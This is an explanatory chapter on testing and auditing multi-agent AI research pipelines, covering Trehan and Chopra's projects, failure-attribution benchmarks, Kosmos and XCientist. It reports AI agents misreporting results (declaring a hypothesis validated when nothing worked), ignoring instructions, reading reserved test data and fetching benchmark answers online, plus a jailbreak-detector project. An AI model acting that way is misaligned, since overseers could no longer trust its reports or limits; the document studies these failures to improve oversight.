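All six agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An idea agent combined two published papers into a research idea and saved it as idea.md. A hypothesis agent turned the idea into testable claims, with datasets and measures, in hypotheses.md. A planning agent then wrote plan.md, a list of tasks, and agent.md, standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments and kept logs. An evaluation agent judged whether the results were a fair test of the hypothesis, a revision agent decided what to change if they weren't, and an outlining agent planned the paper for Claude Code to write. The agents shared a folder for each project and chose which files to read.

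| Project | Idea | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MARL-1 | Train game-playing agents to work out an unfamiliar partner's signals | Failed while Claude Code was implementing it |
| WM-1 | Join a planning method to a model of an unpredictable environment | Failed at evaluation |
| WM-2 | Train a model of an environment on what an image-reading AI perceives, not on pixels | Failed at evaluation |
| AS-1 | Detect jailbreaks by how much a language model's answers vary | Published |

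A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to ignore its safety rules. AS-1 started with a jailbreak detector based on the theory that a jailbreak would make a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The detector worked badly, and the revision agent proposed studying why. One reason was that well-trained models refuse in almost the same words every time, which the detector treated as a sign of safety. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper.

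One success in four attempts is weak evidence of how often the pipeline works. Trehan and Chopra picked AS-1 because it looked easy to carry out, ended most of the failed experiments themselves, and toned down the paper's claims. They also changed the pipeline between attempts, so nobody can tell which change helped. The failures are more informative, because the files show how they developed.

### A failure that began in the plan

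WM-2 was about world models, neural networks that learn to predict what will happen next in an environment so that an agent can practise on the predictions. Dreamer, a well-known example, learns partly by reconstructing each video frame pixel by pixel. The idea agent proposed having Dreamer reconstruct a vision-language model's representation of the frame instead, which might preserve more of what matters for the task.

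The problems began with the hypothesis and the plan, before anyone wrote code. Both called for training on a fixed set of frames, recorded while the system acted at random. But Dreamer has to gather new experience as it learns, so even a perfect implementation of the plan would have been an unfair test.

The coding stage added more faults. Its instructions mentioned modern machine-learning practice, so Claude Code rewrote Dreamer in a different programming framework from the original. The new version needed images of 64 by 64 pixels but first produced them at 31 by 31, then at 79 by 79. Claude Code noticed and fixed these errors because an image of the wrong size doesn't fit into the next calculation. It also passed in zeros instead of the real rewards, which caused no such mismatch but left the part of Dreamer that learns to predict reward with nothing to learn from. Another line of code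 cut the connection through which the new training signal was supposed to reach the model, which disabled the idea being tested.

During execution, an agent announced that the hypothesis was validated because the new version matched the baseline, ordinary Dreamer. The two matched because neither worked, but only the evaluation agent, near the end, rated the implementation's fidelity as low and pointed out that the baseline scored 95% below established results.

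Two simple checks would have stopped this much earlier. A person who knew Dreamer could have read the plan and rejected the fixed frames, and anyone could have run the baseline by itself and compared its score with the published one. The baseline run would also have exposed the zeros. Correcting the plan alone would not have saved the project, because the coding faults would have remained.

### Testing one stage at a time

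A component test is a test of one stage, or of the hand-over between two stages, apart from the whole pipeline. For the system that produced the bicycle study, a developer could proceed like this:

1. Specify the stage. The coding stage receives a plan and some data tables, and must return a script, a table of errors and a list of every data table the script read.
2. Test it on cases with known answers. The developer makes up hire records in which forecasts reduce the error by exactly 5%, and others in which they make no difference, and compares the stage's results with these figures.
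3. Plant a fault. The developer gives the reviewing agent a script that uses measured rainfall and sees whether it objects.
4. Test the hand-over. The developer gives the writing agent a plan and a script that disagree, and sees which of them the paper describes.
5. Add one stage at a time. Once search and planning work together, the developer connects the coding stage. If a new kind of error then appears, the new stage and its connection are the first places to look.
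6. Rerun the tests whenever a model changes.

Each of these tests requires an intermediate output that someone can read. If a single model went straight from the question to the paper, there would be no table of errors to compare with the known 5%, and the developer would see only a good or bad recommendation. For the hand-over test, the developer also has to be able to edit the plan and put it back, which is possible with a plain text file but mostly not with the internal state of a neural network.

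Trehan and Chopra came to work in a similar way. They separated writing code from running it so they could check a script before it used hours of computing time, and included small trial runs in the plan. They also found that the evaluation agent was too optimistic when it read the coding agent's reports, and recommend that it read the raw logs and data.

Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, describe a larger pipeline of 23 agents that has to save named files, such as a research plan and an assessment of the results, before it can count a run as successful. They explain that some faults only become visible after several hours, and that saved files let a person examine or resume the run instead of starting again. They are also clear that software can confirm that a file exists and has the right format, but not that its science is correct. (XCientist, a later case, uses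 similar validation contracts and can switch individual components off.)

### Ten stages at 95%

Testing stages one by one is worth the trouble partly because small error rates accumulate. If a pipeline has n stages, each stage is right with probability p, and the failures are independent, then the whole pipeline is right with probability

P(all correct) = pⁿ.

If each of ten stages is free of faults 95% of the time, the whole pipeline is free of faults about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so about four projects in ten contain a fault. At 99% per stage, the pipeline reaches about 90% (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). For the whole pipeline to reach 99%, each stage would need about 99.9%.

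In practice, failures are often not independent, which can make the pipeline's success rate higher or lower. Suppose every stage always succeeds on the easy half of projects and succeeds 90% of the time on the hard half. Each stage still averages 95%, but the pipeline now gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 67% of projects right, because the failures cluster in the same hard projects.

Shared weaknesses do more damage when one stage is supposed to check another. If the coding stage makes a mistake in 5% of projects and a reviewing agent misses 10% of those mistakes, 0.5% of projects end with an undetected mistake. If both agents run on the same model and misunderstand the same things, the reviewer might miss 80% of the mistakes, leaving 4% of projects with an undetected one. All six of Trehan and Chopra's agents ran on the same model.

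The developer can calculate the probability that every stage is right without assuming the stages are independent. It equals the first stage's reliability, times the second's when the first was right, times the third's when the first two were right, and so on. The developer can therefore multiply the stages' scores, as long as each later stage was tested on correct outputs from the real earlier stages. Examples written by hand may be tidier, and so easier to handle, than the search agent's correct outputs.

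Even this calculation leaves out recovery, since a later stage sometimes repairs an earlier mistake. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on a method for improving the software around agents, planted single-step faults in 297 successful runs and replayed them. With two faults at once, 81% of runs failed, more than with either fault alone, but about a fifth still succeeded.

### Scores for steps and scores for projects

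AstaBench, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests agents on both individual research tasks and whole studies. Its more than 2,400 problems fall into four categories: understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a study from start to finish. Ai2's *AstaBench* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release in August 2025 was Ai2's own Asta v0, which scored 53.0% overall, compared with 43.3% for the runner-up.

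The hardest start-to-finish test required the agent to turn an idea into working code and a written report. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that its best agent completed roughly 60–70% of the required steps, but completed every step in only 3% of projects. This gap is unsurprising given the formula above, by which ten independent steps with a 70% success rate each would all succeed 2.8% of the time. Ai2's projects may not have ten steps each, however.

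In the results Ai2 published on April 30, 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 58.0% overall, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 55.3%, GPT-5.5 at 52.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 49.6%. GPT-5.5 was the best of the new models at coding and data analysis but did worse than Opus 4.7 on complete studies. The scores for complete studies need some caution because a Claude model does the judging. Ai2 didn't report a new figure for perfect projects, so the 3% describes a 2025 agent, and current models may well do better.

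The same results show why developers should repeat component tests after changing a model. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 10.2 points on complete studies but scored slightly lower on coding, so a pipeline that used the model only to write code could have got a little worse after the upgrade. The model used as a judge can change too. Ai2 had to replace the one that scored complete studies after its provider retired it, and the replacement was stricter about invented results and placeholder code.

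Scores are also low on other tests of complete work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, a test of replicating whole astrophysics papers.

### A correct split of the wrong things

Even careful component tests miss some faults. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, gives an example from his attempt to build a program that identifies songs as the band Goose plays them live. A research system based on language models proposed and ran the experiments. One experiment trained a classifier to decide whether two recordings were performances of the same song.

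The system paired recordings and randomly divided the pairs between training and testing. No pair was in both sets, so a test of the splitting stage would have passed. But the same recording could appear with one partner in training and another in testing, so the classifier could do well by recognising recordings from the training set.

Such overlap is almost unavoidable when each recording belongs to many pairs. If each belongs to ten and four-fifths of all pairs go to training, the chance that a recording in a test pair has none of its other nine pairs in training is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. When Meiklejohn corrected the split so that no recording appeared in both training and test pairs, the classifier's score fell, though some real signal remained.

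The splitting stage met its specification, but the specification was about pairs, and the report's claim was about performances the classifier had never encountered. A hand-over test could have caught this by planting one recording on both sides of the split. But a component test can only check for what its author thought to specify, so someone would first have had to realise that recordings mattered, rather than pairs.

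Meiklejohn then started again with a written method, which the system also violated. The method reserved 25 recordings of five songs for a final test, but the system's analyses opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its approach. The files were labelled as reserved, but nothing stopped the program from reading them. He concludes that safeguards have to be working code that can halt a run. This is one person's account of one project, but Trehan and Chopra had a similar experience with a coding agent that kept reverting to outdated software against explicit instructions.

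WM-1 had a different flaw, which a test of any single stage could easily have missed. Its hypothesis was that the new planner would avoid disasters better than an existing one. The system compared them in FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into holes. Both planners had almost no disasters, so the game was too easy to show whether the new one was better. A developer could have tested each planner and the scoring separately and found nothing wrong with them.

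### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the general case for checking steps before these systems existed, in their 2022 essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". They contrast systems built from steps that people understand, where people supervise the reasoning in each step, with systems that developers optimise end to end for good final results.

They prefer supervising the process for two main reasons. It can work for tasks whose results arrive too late or are too hard to measure, such as long-range forecasts. It may also be safer, because a system trained only on results can learn to produce whatever scores well, including results that merely look good.

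Stuhlmüller and Byun applied this in Elicit, a research assistant they were developing at the non-profit Ought. Elicit divides a literature review into smaller tasks, such as finding papers and extracting particular details from each, instead of relying on a single model trained to write reviews that readers like. It can put these details in a table with one row per paper, so a user who doubts an entry can check it against the paper. If the answer is wrong, the user can see whether Elicit found the wrong papers or extracted the wrong details from the right ones.

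WM-2 illustrates the danger of supervising outcomes alone. "The new version matches the baseline" was a favourable outcome, and a system that learned from such outcomes would have learned to repeat its mistakes. But supervising the process only helps if the supervisor can recognise a bad step, and Meiklejohn's random split of pairs would look fine to many people reading the code. The steps that people prescribe may also not be the best way to do the research, an issue that returns with Anthropic's automated alignment researchers. Developers will usually want both kinds of check, and the two overlap in practice, since a test with a known answer supervises the outcome of a single stage.

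### Finding the agent and the step

After a pipeline fails, someone has to find the step where the failure began. In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which three experts marked this step and the agent responsible. The experts needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes a run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first answers.

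Language models did much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent and was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 21% for a random choice. Going through the log step by step worked best for finding the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, barely better than the 12% expected from a random choice. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for steps fell almost to zero.

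*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found the same gap on Who&When's logs from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of runs but the right step in only 6.9%, which suggests that it often picked the right agent for the wrong reason. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a simple program that looks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the same kind of logs, each found the right step 17.2% of the time. On logs from automatically generated systems, GPT-4o found it 30.2% of the time and the program 12.7%.

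Part of the difficulty lies in the records. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that in at least 21% of its cases nobody could reliably locate the failure from such a log. They collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs, outputs and system settings, in a benchmark they call TraceElephant. An agent that could browse these records did much better than the same agent with outputs alone:

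| Information available to the judging agent | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, plus the task's correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record, plus the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete record, without the correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Complete record, the correct answer and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The third row is closest to research, where nobody has the answer in advance. These runs were attempts to answer questions or fix software, so the figures could differ for research projects. Still, the table gives a practical reason to save each stage's inputs as well as its outputs. If the writing agent in the bicycle study received only the plan, a record of its input would show at once why it wrote "forecasts".

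Newer benchmarks avoid the experts' uncertainty by planting the error. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failures made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the cases where this changed the outcome. Planted errors seem easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because methods already score close to the maximum on them. In the paper's own tests, the *VERSE* method named the exact step in 36.9% of runs with a planted fault, but chose a step that experts had marked in only 22.6% of naturally failed coding runs. Natural failures can also contain several errors. TRAIL, a dataset surveyed in *CatchBench* (2026), has 841 errors in 148 runs, or nearly six per run.

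With that many errors, which agent is at fault depends partly on how fault is defined. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it didn't. By this rule, if the bicycle system had an agent whose job was to check data sources, that agent would be responsible for the rainfall error, even though the coding agent introduced it. Anyone repairing the system should probably look at both agents.

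A run can fail without any agent being at fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 25 Magentic-One runs in which a content filter blocked a request and the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels attributed all 25 failures to an agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 runs from a different set of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

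*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing one part at a time (the agent, the surrounding software or the environment) and rerunning the same work to see whether the failure persists. It would let software suggest which step likely caused the failure but have a person decide. For WM-2, a developer could replace the rewritten Dreamer code with the original and keep the plan unchanged. If the baseline's score recovered, the rewrite was the main problem. If it stayed far below the published results, the developer would have good reason to read the plan.

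## Kosmos: reports that link each statement to code or a paper

Finding one bad step in a long log is slow, even for experts. If each sentence of the report pointed to the step that produced it, a reader could start from a doubtful claim instead of the top of the log. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific launched in November 2025, produces reports of this kind. In *announcing kosmos*, the company promises that users can trace every conclusion to particular lines of code or passages in the literature.

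### Two hundred tasks and a shared memory

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it works on them for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks at once. Data-analysis agents write and run code in Jupyter notebooks, which keep code and its output together in one file. Literature agents find papers and read them.
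2. It adds a summary of each result to a structured store of what the run has found so far. Mitchener and colleagues call this store a world model, though it has little in common with the neural networks of that name in Trehan and Chopra's projects.
3. It queries the store to propose tasks for the next cycle.
4. When it judges that it has met the objective, it writes up the main discoveries and links each statement and figure to a notebook or a publication.

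In an average run, Kosmos performs 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature searches, writing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. No language model could process all of that at once, so the agents share summaries of their findings through the store. If a summary overstates the result in a notebook, later tasks will start from the overstatement. The links let a reader check the notebook directly.

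### From a sentence to its notebook

One of the published runs used measurements of neurons from eight connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. Kosmos was asked to look for principles that hold across species. According to its report, the number of synapses per neuron and the number of other neurons each one connects to are "most parsimoniously described by log-normal" distributions. In these distributions, most neurons have few connections and a small number have very many, and the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve.

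The sentence ends with the label r3, which links to the record of a single agent's task. The agent fitted exponential, power-law and log-normal curves to the counts and concluded that the log-normal curve described them best.

A preprint by human researchers had already drawn the same conclusion from the same data, so Mitchener and colleagues could compare its fitted values with Kosmos's. The values correlated at 0.77 for synapses but only 0.46 for connected neurons. In four cases Kosmos fitted a negative mean for the logarithms, which would give the median neuron less than one synapse or partner. Mitchener and colleagues attributed this to known faults in the curve-fitting software and left those cases out. The main finding seems safe, since Kosmos reached it again with language models that predate the preprint. But the sentence in the report doesn't mention the impossible values, so a reader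 would have to look at the fits to find them.

### Checking 102 statements

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. They sorted the statements into data analysis, literature review and synthesis, which means an interpretation that combines results. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported, refuted or unsure. Where an expert was unsure because the wording was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite answer. The experts supported 79.4% of the statements. The published percentages imply these counts:

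| Type of statement | Supported | Share | How the expert judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | Repeated the analysis with their own code |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | Searched the literature |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | Decided whether the inference was reasonable, assuming that its context was correct |

The synthesis score is based on only 19 statements, so a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 36% to 77%. The interval would be wider if it accounted for all the statements coming from three reports.

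The experts were instructed not to open the links. This was sensible, because someone who starts from Kosmos's code may repeat its mistakes, but it means the experts tested whether the statements were true, not whether the links supported them. Kosmos is built for what Rasheed and colleagues call provenance coverage, but the 79.4% does not measure provenance soundness. Google Research's *Science One Framework* requires a trustworthy report to have both.

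A statement can link correctly to its source and still be false. In one refuted example, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the brains of a group of mice. The expert found only a weak correlation, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the agent had somehow mixed up the values for some of the animals. A link from the statement to the notebook would have worked, but the notebook would have contained the wrong number.

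### When the link is sound and the inference is not

The low score for synthesis is more worrying than it looks, because the experts assumed the underlying results were correct, and in a real report those can be wrong too. If a synthesis statement depends on two data-analysis statements that are each right 85.5% of the time, the inference from them is reasonable 57.9% of the time, and the errors are independent, then all three will hold only about 42% of the time (0.855² × 0.579 ≈ 0.42).

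An example comes from the same study of mice, which asked how cooling protects the brain from injury. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipid in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. The control group was in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from either. Kosmos inferred that the brain was remodelling its membranes to adapt to the cold. The expert refuted this, partly because the control group fell between the other two, and partly because such a small shift might not affect the membrane or might be cancelled out by other changes.

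Anyone who followed the link would find 31.0% and 30.0%, as reported. But the inference depends on one percentage point making a meaningful difference to a membrane, and the notebook contains no reason to think it does. Readers can check a number against a line of code and a citation against a passage, but synthesis is harder to check because the step from several results to an explanation often depends on knowledge that is in none of them. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value, and they report that the evaluators found its claims too strong.

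Sometimes the missing knowledge would have been easy to look up. In a study of heart scarring, Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant disrupts the site where miR-222, a small RNA molecule, attaches to the transcript of the gene SOD2. The published figure links this claim to task r41. Mitchener and colleagues found that current databases predict no miR-222 site at that position. Earlier research shows that miR-222 attaches somewhere in the same region, so a reader who checked only that research might easily accept the whole claim.

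People can miss a bad inference even when they have everything they need. In a diabetes study, Kosmos invented a score to rank genetic variants by how well the evidence explained their protective effect:

score = P × (1 + C + E).

P is the probability that the variant is the causal one. C counts how many of three kinds of biological data agree with the expected direction. E adds one point if software predicts that the variant disrupts a site where a regulatory protein binds to DNA, and another if the laboratory method ChIP-seq supports the prediction. Kosmos then reported that ChIP-seq had confirmed the predicted sites 3.3 times as often among the top fifth of variants as among the bottom fifth. Mitchener and colleagues present this as confirmation that the ranking works.

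But the score already includes a point for ChIP-seq support. Take two variants with P = 0.5 and C = 2, both with a predicted disruption. The one without ChIP-seq support scores 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2, and the one with it scores 2.5. Variants with ChIP-seq support would therefore rise in the ranking even if the rest of the formula were worthless, so at least part of the 3.3-fold difference is circular. The figure links to task r23, and there is no reason to doubt the arithmetic there, but the circularity weakens the figure as evidence for the score. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to produce unusual measures that are hard to interpret.

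### The cost of following every link

Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete a notebook. At those rates, the 1,500 papers in an average run would take 375 hours and the 166 notebooks 332 hours, or about four months of full-time work in total. (Seven academic groups who worked with Kosmos gave a higher estimate, averaging 6.1 months, for findings like those of a full run.)

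Checking the report takes much less effort than the original work. An average report tells three or four discovery stories, each with about 25 claims that draw on eight or nine tasks, for a total of 75 to 100 claims and 24 to 36 tasks. Nobody has published timings for this, but if understanding each task's record takes half an hour and comparing each claim with it takes five minutes, checking the whole report would take between 18 and 26 hours. A reader who redid every task as a two-hour notebook would need 48 to 72 hours, about a tenth of the effort of the original work, which is a reasonable result by the criterion of Rasheed and colleagues.

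Two or three days of an expert's time is still a lot for one report, particularly when a user can order another the same evening. If the 79.4% accuracy rate applies generally, the report contains 15 to 21 wrong statements, and nothing marks which ones they are. A reader with little time should probably check the synthesis statements first, since they made up 19% of the sample but 38% of its errors. However, the links help least with these statements. Mitchener and colleagues accept that no automated method can yet reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important, and that picking out the valuable discoveries takes a lot of expert time.

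A reader who checked every link would still see only part of the run, because the report draws directly on at most 36 of roughly 200 tasks and links only to evidence that Kosmos used. The links also don't show how people shaped a report. In an Alzheimer's disease study, Kosmos wrote one report after 8 cycles and another after 35. The team preferred the story in the earlier one, wrote new titles and summaries for its discoveries, and had Kosmos generate a final report from these, using the tasks from all 35 cycles. Mitchener and colleagues disclose this in their methods section.

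The team also confirmed some findings by having Kosmos's own data-analysis agent test them five times. All five attempts supported the Alzheimer's result. This makes it less likely that the result came from a random slip in one notebook, but it is weak evidence against a mistake the agent makes consistently. The agent was also told which claim it was testing.

### Answers from the internet

Researchers outside Edison have tested Kosmos in radiation biology (*When AI Does Science*, 2025) and on two prediction tasks (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, *DiscoveryAgent*, 2026). The prediction tasks have held-out data, which allows a direct comparison with other systems. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues used them to evaluate their own rival system against the version of Kosmos that Edison offered online in April 2026.

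In one task, each system had to build a program that sorts variable stars into seven classes by how their brightness changes. Queen and colleagues scored the programs by balanced accuracy on stars that the systems had not seen. Kosmos's program scored 85.1%. DiscoveryAgent's scored 86.2%, a difference small enough to be chance, and a program that used features designed by experts scored 83.6%. This is a good result for Kosmos, and it came from a competitor's test. (The same team also found that auditing agents had more trouble spotting planted errors in Kosmos's records than in DiscoveryAgent's, a comparison that belongs to a later case.)

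The other task used ProteinGym, a public benchmark built from laboratory measurements of how mutations change what proteins do. Queen and colleagues withheld some of these measurements and had the systems predict them. They left Kosmos out of the results because they found that its run had retrieved benchmark labels and scores from the internet. The labels are the measured effects, so a system that has them doesn't need to predict anything. An early run of DiscoveryAgent also downloaded test data.

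A link from a statement to a notebook offers little protection here. A report might state that a model's predictions correlate with the measured effects at 0.9, with a link to a notebook that calculates exactly 0.9. The statement would be true, and rerunning the notebook would give the same number. But if one of the files the notebook loads contains the answers, the result is worthless as evidence that the model can predict. A different agent might have downloaded that file in an earlier task, and there would be no reason to cite that task in the report. The 9% in the bicycle study had the same weakness.

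In 2025, Mitchener and colleagues listed Kosmos's inability to fetch public data from outside sources by itself as a limitation. By April 2026 it could do so, and users could no longer rely on that limitation as a safeguard. According to Edison Scientific, "Legacy Kosmos" passed each task to an agent with a hand-made set of tools, while the company's 2026 approach drops these tools and lets the models write whatever code they need. The 2025 version did not let scientists intervene during a run, but Edison's research staff have since directed Kosmos in building a model that reads diagrams of molecules in patents. The 79.4% figure applies to the 2025 version, and a newer one could be better or worse.

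Edison or its users could close much of this gap by recording where every input file came from. They could also rerun the cited notebooks on a computer with no internet connection and only the scientist's original data. This would take almost no human time, and any notebook that depends on a downloaded file would stop with an error. The rerun would not detect published measurements that a language model memorized in training and wrote into the code, so for a public benchmark like ProteinGym someone would still have to read the notebook.

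## XCientist: keeping claims tied to sources, code and experiments

A link from a sentence to a notebook is of little use if the notebook tests a different idea. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how XCientist, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran into this problem while trying to improve traffic forecasts.

The project started from Graph WaveNet, a neural network that forecasts traffic. The plan was to keep this network and add a component that corrects its forecasts, but XCientist's first version replaced Graph WaveNet. That version's forecasts were off by 1.723 on average, compared with 1.588 for Graph WaveNet.

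Anyone who read only the plan and the score would conclude that the correction makes forecasts worse, but nobody had tested it. A good score would have been more dangerous. If the replacement had reached 1.5, a paper could have claimed that the correction improves Graph WaveNet, and every number in it would have matched the code's output. XCientist's later versions restored Graph WaveNet and changed only the correction, and the fifth reduced the error to 1.556.

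Other systems depart from their plans too. Wang and colleagues found the same swap in a run of The AI Scientist v2, where a proposed plug-in for an existing model became a separate model. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had coding agents do research and checked for departures from the plan, such as a baseline named in the plan but missing from the code. It found departures at a rate of 17.9% for Claude Code, 20.5% for Codex and 33.3% for Kimi Code. Papers by human authors can also differ from their code. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of such mismatches, takes many of its examples from problems that people reported in code repositories.

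### What counts as claim drift

Wang and colleagues define claim drift so that it applies only to claims that a system still presents as supported. Each claim needs certain relations to hold between it and the records behind it. If r(c) is 1 when relation r holds for claim c and 0 when it fails, then

c has drifted ⇔ the system accepts c, and r(c) = 0 for at least one relation that c requires.

There are three kinds of relation:

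| Relation | What has to match | Example of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to idea | What the proposal attributes to a source, and what the source found under which conditions | A finding from a narrow setting becomes support for a general design |
| Idea to implementation | The method that gets the credit, and the code that ran | A replacement's score counts as the score of an addition |
| Experiment to claim | The conclusion, and what the completed experiments can support | One component gets the credit for the whole system's gain, though nobody tested it separately |

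The false sentence in the bicycle study belongs in the middle row, because it attributes a result to forecasts when the result came from measured rain.

Changing a design is not drift if the description changes with it. If XCientist had kept its replacement model and described it as a replacement, the claim would have matched the code. Negative results and untested hypotheses don't count as drift either.

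Often an auditor can't tell whether a relation holds, because the file that would settle the matter is missing. Wang and colleagues therefore label each claim as supported, drifted or unverifiable, and calculate

audit claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) / claims.

One of the three research tasks was to design a memory for language-model agents that works without further training. On this task, 49 of XCientist's claims depended on the described method being the one that ran. None had drifted and two were unverifiable, so the combined rate of drifted and unverifiable claims is (0 + 2) / 49, or 4.1%.

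This measure's name is misleading, because a system can have a high drift rate without any known drift. On the same task and relation, a rival system, InternAgent-1.5, scored 100%. The audit found no mismatches among its 16 claims but couldn't verify any of them. The counts of mismatched and unverifiable claims therefore need to appear beside the rate, and Wang and colleagues do publish them.

### From the literature to a tested method

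XCientist tries to keep the three relations intact while a project is still changing. It works roughly as follows:

1. It draws on an evidence graph of nearly 50,000 computer-science papers. A language model reads the full text of each paper, because abstracts usually leave out baselines and test conditions. For each problem, component or limitation, it stores keywords, a summary, an interpretation and a word-for-word quotation. The graph also links methods to the baselines and datasets in their papers, with about 1.15 million links in all.
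2. It describes an idea as a list of components, each with a role, a source, known risks and a proposed test. It searches for better ideas by adding, removing or replacing components. When it merges several candidates, it records which components it rejected and why.
3. It writes a validation contract for each stage of the experiment. The contract sets out the goal, the input files, the folders the stage may write to, the outputs it must deliver and the condition for finishing.
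4. A worker agent carries out the stage, and a separate validator agent checks the resulting files against the contract. The validator's instructions are to judge by the files and not by the worker's summary, and to fail any run that doesn't use real data. After a failure the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
5. It runs the baseline and the full method under the same conditions. It then repeats the experiment once for each component with that component switched off, which is possible because the contract requires the code to include these switches.
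6. A scheduler reads the validators' verdicts and refuses to treat a partly complete stage as finished. If XCientist runs out of attempts, it records that as the reason it stopped.

In the traffic project, one version of the correction included a filter meant to remove information that Graph WaveNet had already captured. In a component test, switching the filter off changed the average error by only 0.0019, or about 0.12%, so XCientist replaced the filter with a component that favors corrections containing new information. Removing the new component raised the error by 0.0042 and made the forecasts less robust to missing input.

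An increase of 0.0042 is only about 0.3% of the final error, and it could be partly noise, since the published traffic results don't include the spread over repeated runs. But the separate tests let a reader see how small it is. Without them, the paper would have shown only that the whole system beat Graph WaveNet, and the reader might have credited whichever component had the best explanation.

The third task, which used neural networks to solve heat-flow equations, shows how detailed records can narrow a conclusion. Between the first and last versions, the method's average rank on three benchmarks improved from 6.33 to 2.33. But on one benchmark its error was 0.151, compared with 0.007 for an existing method. XCientist retained the claims that the new method did better on two benchmarks and worse on the other.

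The experiments don't always meet the contracts' requirements. The final memory system raised a score for agreement with reference answers from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64.2% less text per question, but some components had no matching test. Wang and colleagues therefore make a claim only about the system as a whole. Under XCientist's own rules, a study with a missing component test isn't fully validated.

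The idea of a contract for evidence is older than XCientist. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a pipeline with one check before any code runs and another after it finishes. A claim reaches the report only if it has an identifier for a real run, all the required files, a status of "finished" and, where the contract specifies them, valid scores. These checks would catch an invented result but not necessarily the traffic mistake, since the replacement model also ran to the end and produced real scores. Catching that mistake requires comparing the code with the idea, and XCientist uses a language model for this, which can be wrong.

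Google Research also uses a checking agent, but in the writing stage. The agent compares each claim in the paper with its declared source, and if the claim goes beyond that source, the system restates it more cautiously instead of deleting it. Rewording can't make up for a comparison that nobody ran, which is a good reason to check during the experiments as well.

### Auditing four systems

Wang and colleagues compared XCientist with InternAgent-1.5, The AI Scientist v2 and EvoScientist on all three tasks. A language model extracted the main claims that each system presented as established, merged duplicates, and searched the system's files for evidence within a fixed budget. It then gave each claim a label for every relation the claim required. Software checked that the quotations the model relied on existed, and recalculated numbers where it could. For a claim about which method had run,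 the audit required a record of the code's execution as well as the code itself.

XCientist had the lowest rate in all nine combinations of task and relation:

| Relation | XCientist, range over three tasks | The other three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to idea | 8.3–16.7% | 37.5–88.9% |
| Idea to implementation | 4.1–8.6% | 37.5–100% |
| Experiment to claim | 3.6–7.5% | 10.0–50.0% |

These gaps are large, but they come mostly from claims that the audit couldn't check. Adding up the published counts over all tasks and relations makes this clear. (A claim that needs two relations counts twice here.)

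| System | Records | Drifted | Unverifiable | Drifted, after expanded review | Unverifiable, after expanded review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCientist | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 | 9 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 | 7 |

In the first audit, XCientist and EvoScientist both had confirmed drift in under 1% of records, but half of EvoScientist's records were unverifiable, compared with 7.2% of XCientist's. The audit therefore mainly shows that XCientist's claims were easier to check. On its own, it is much weaker evidence that they were more often right.

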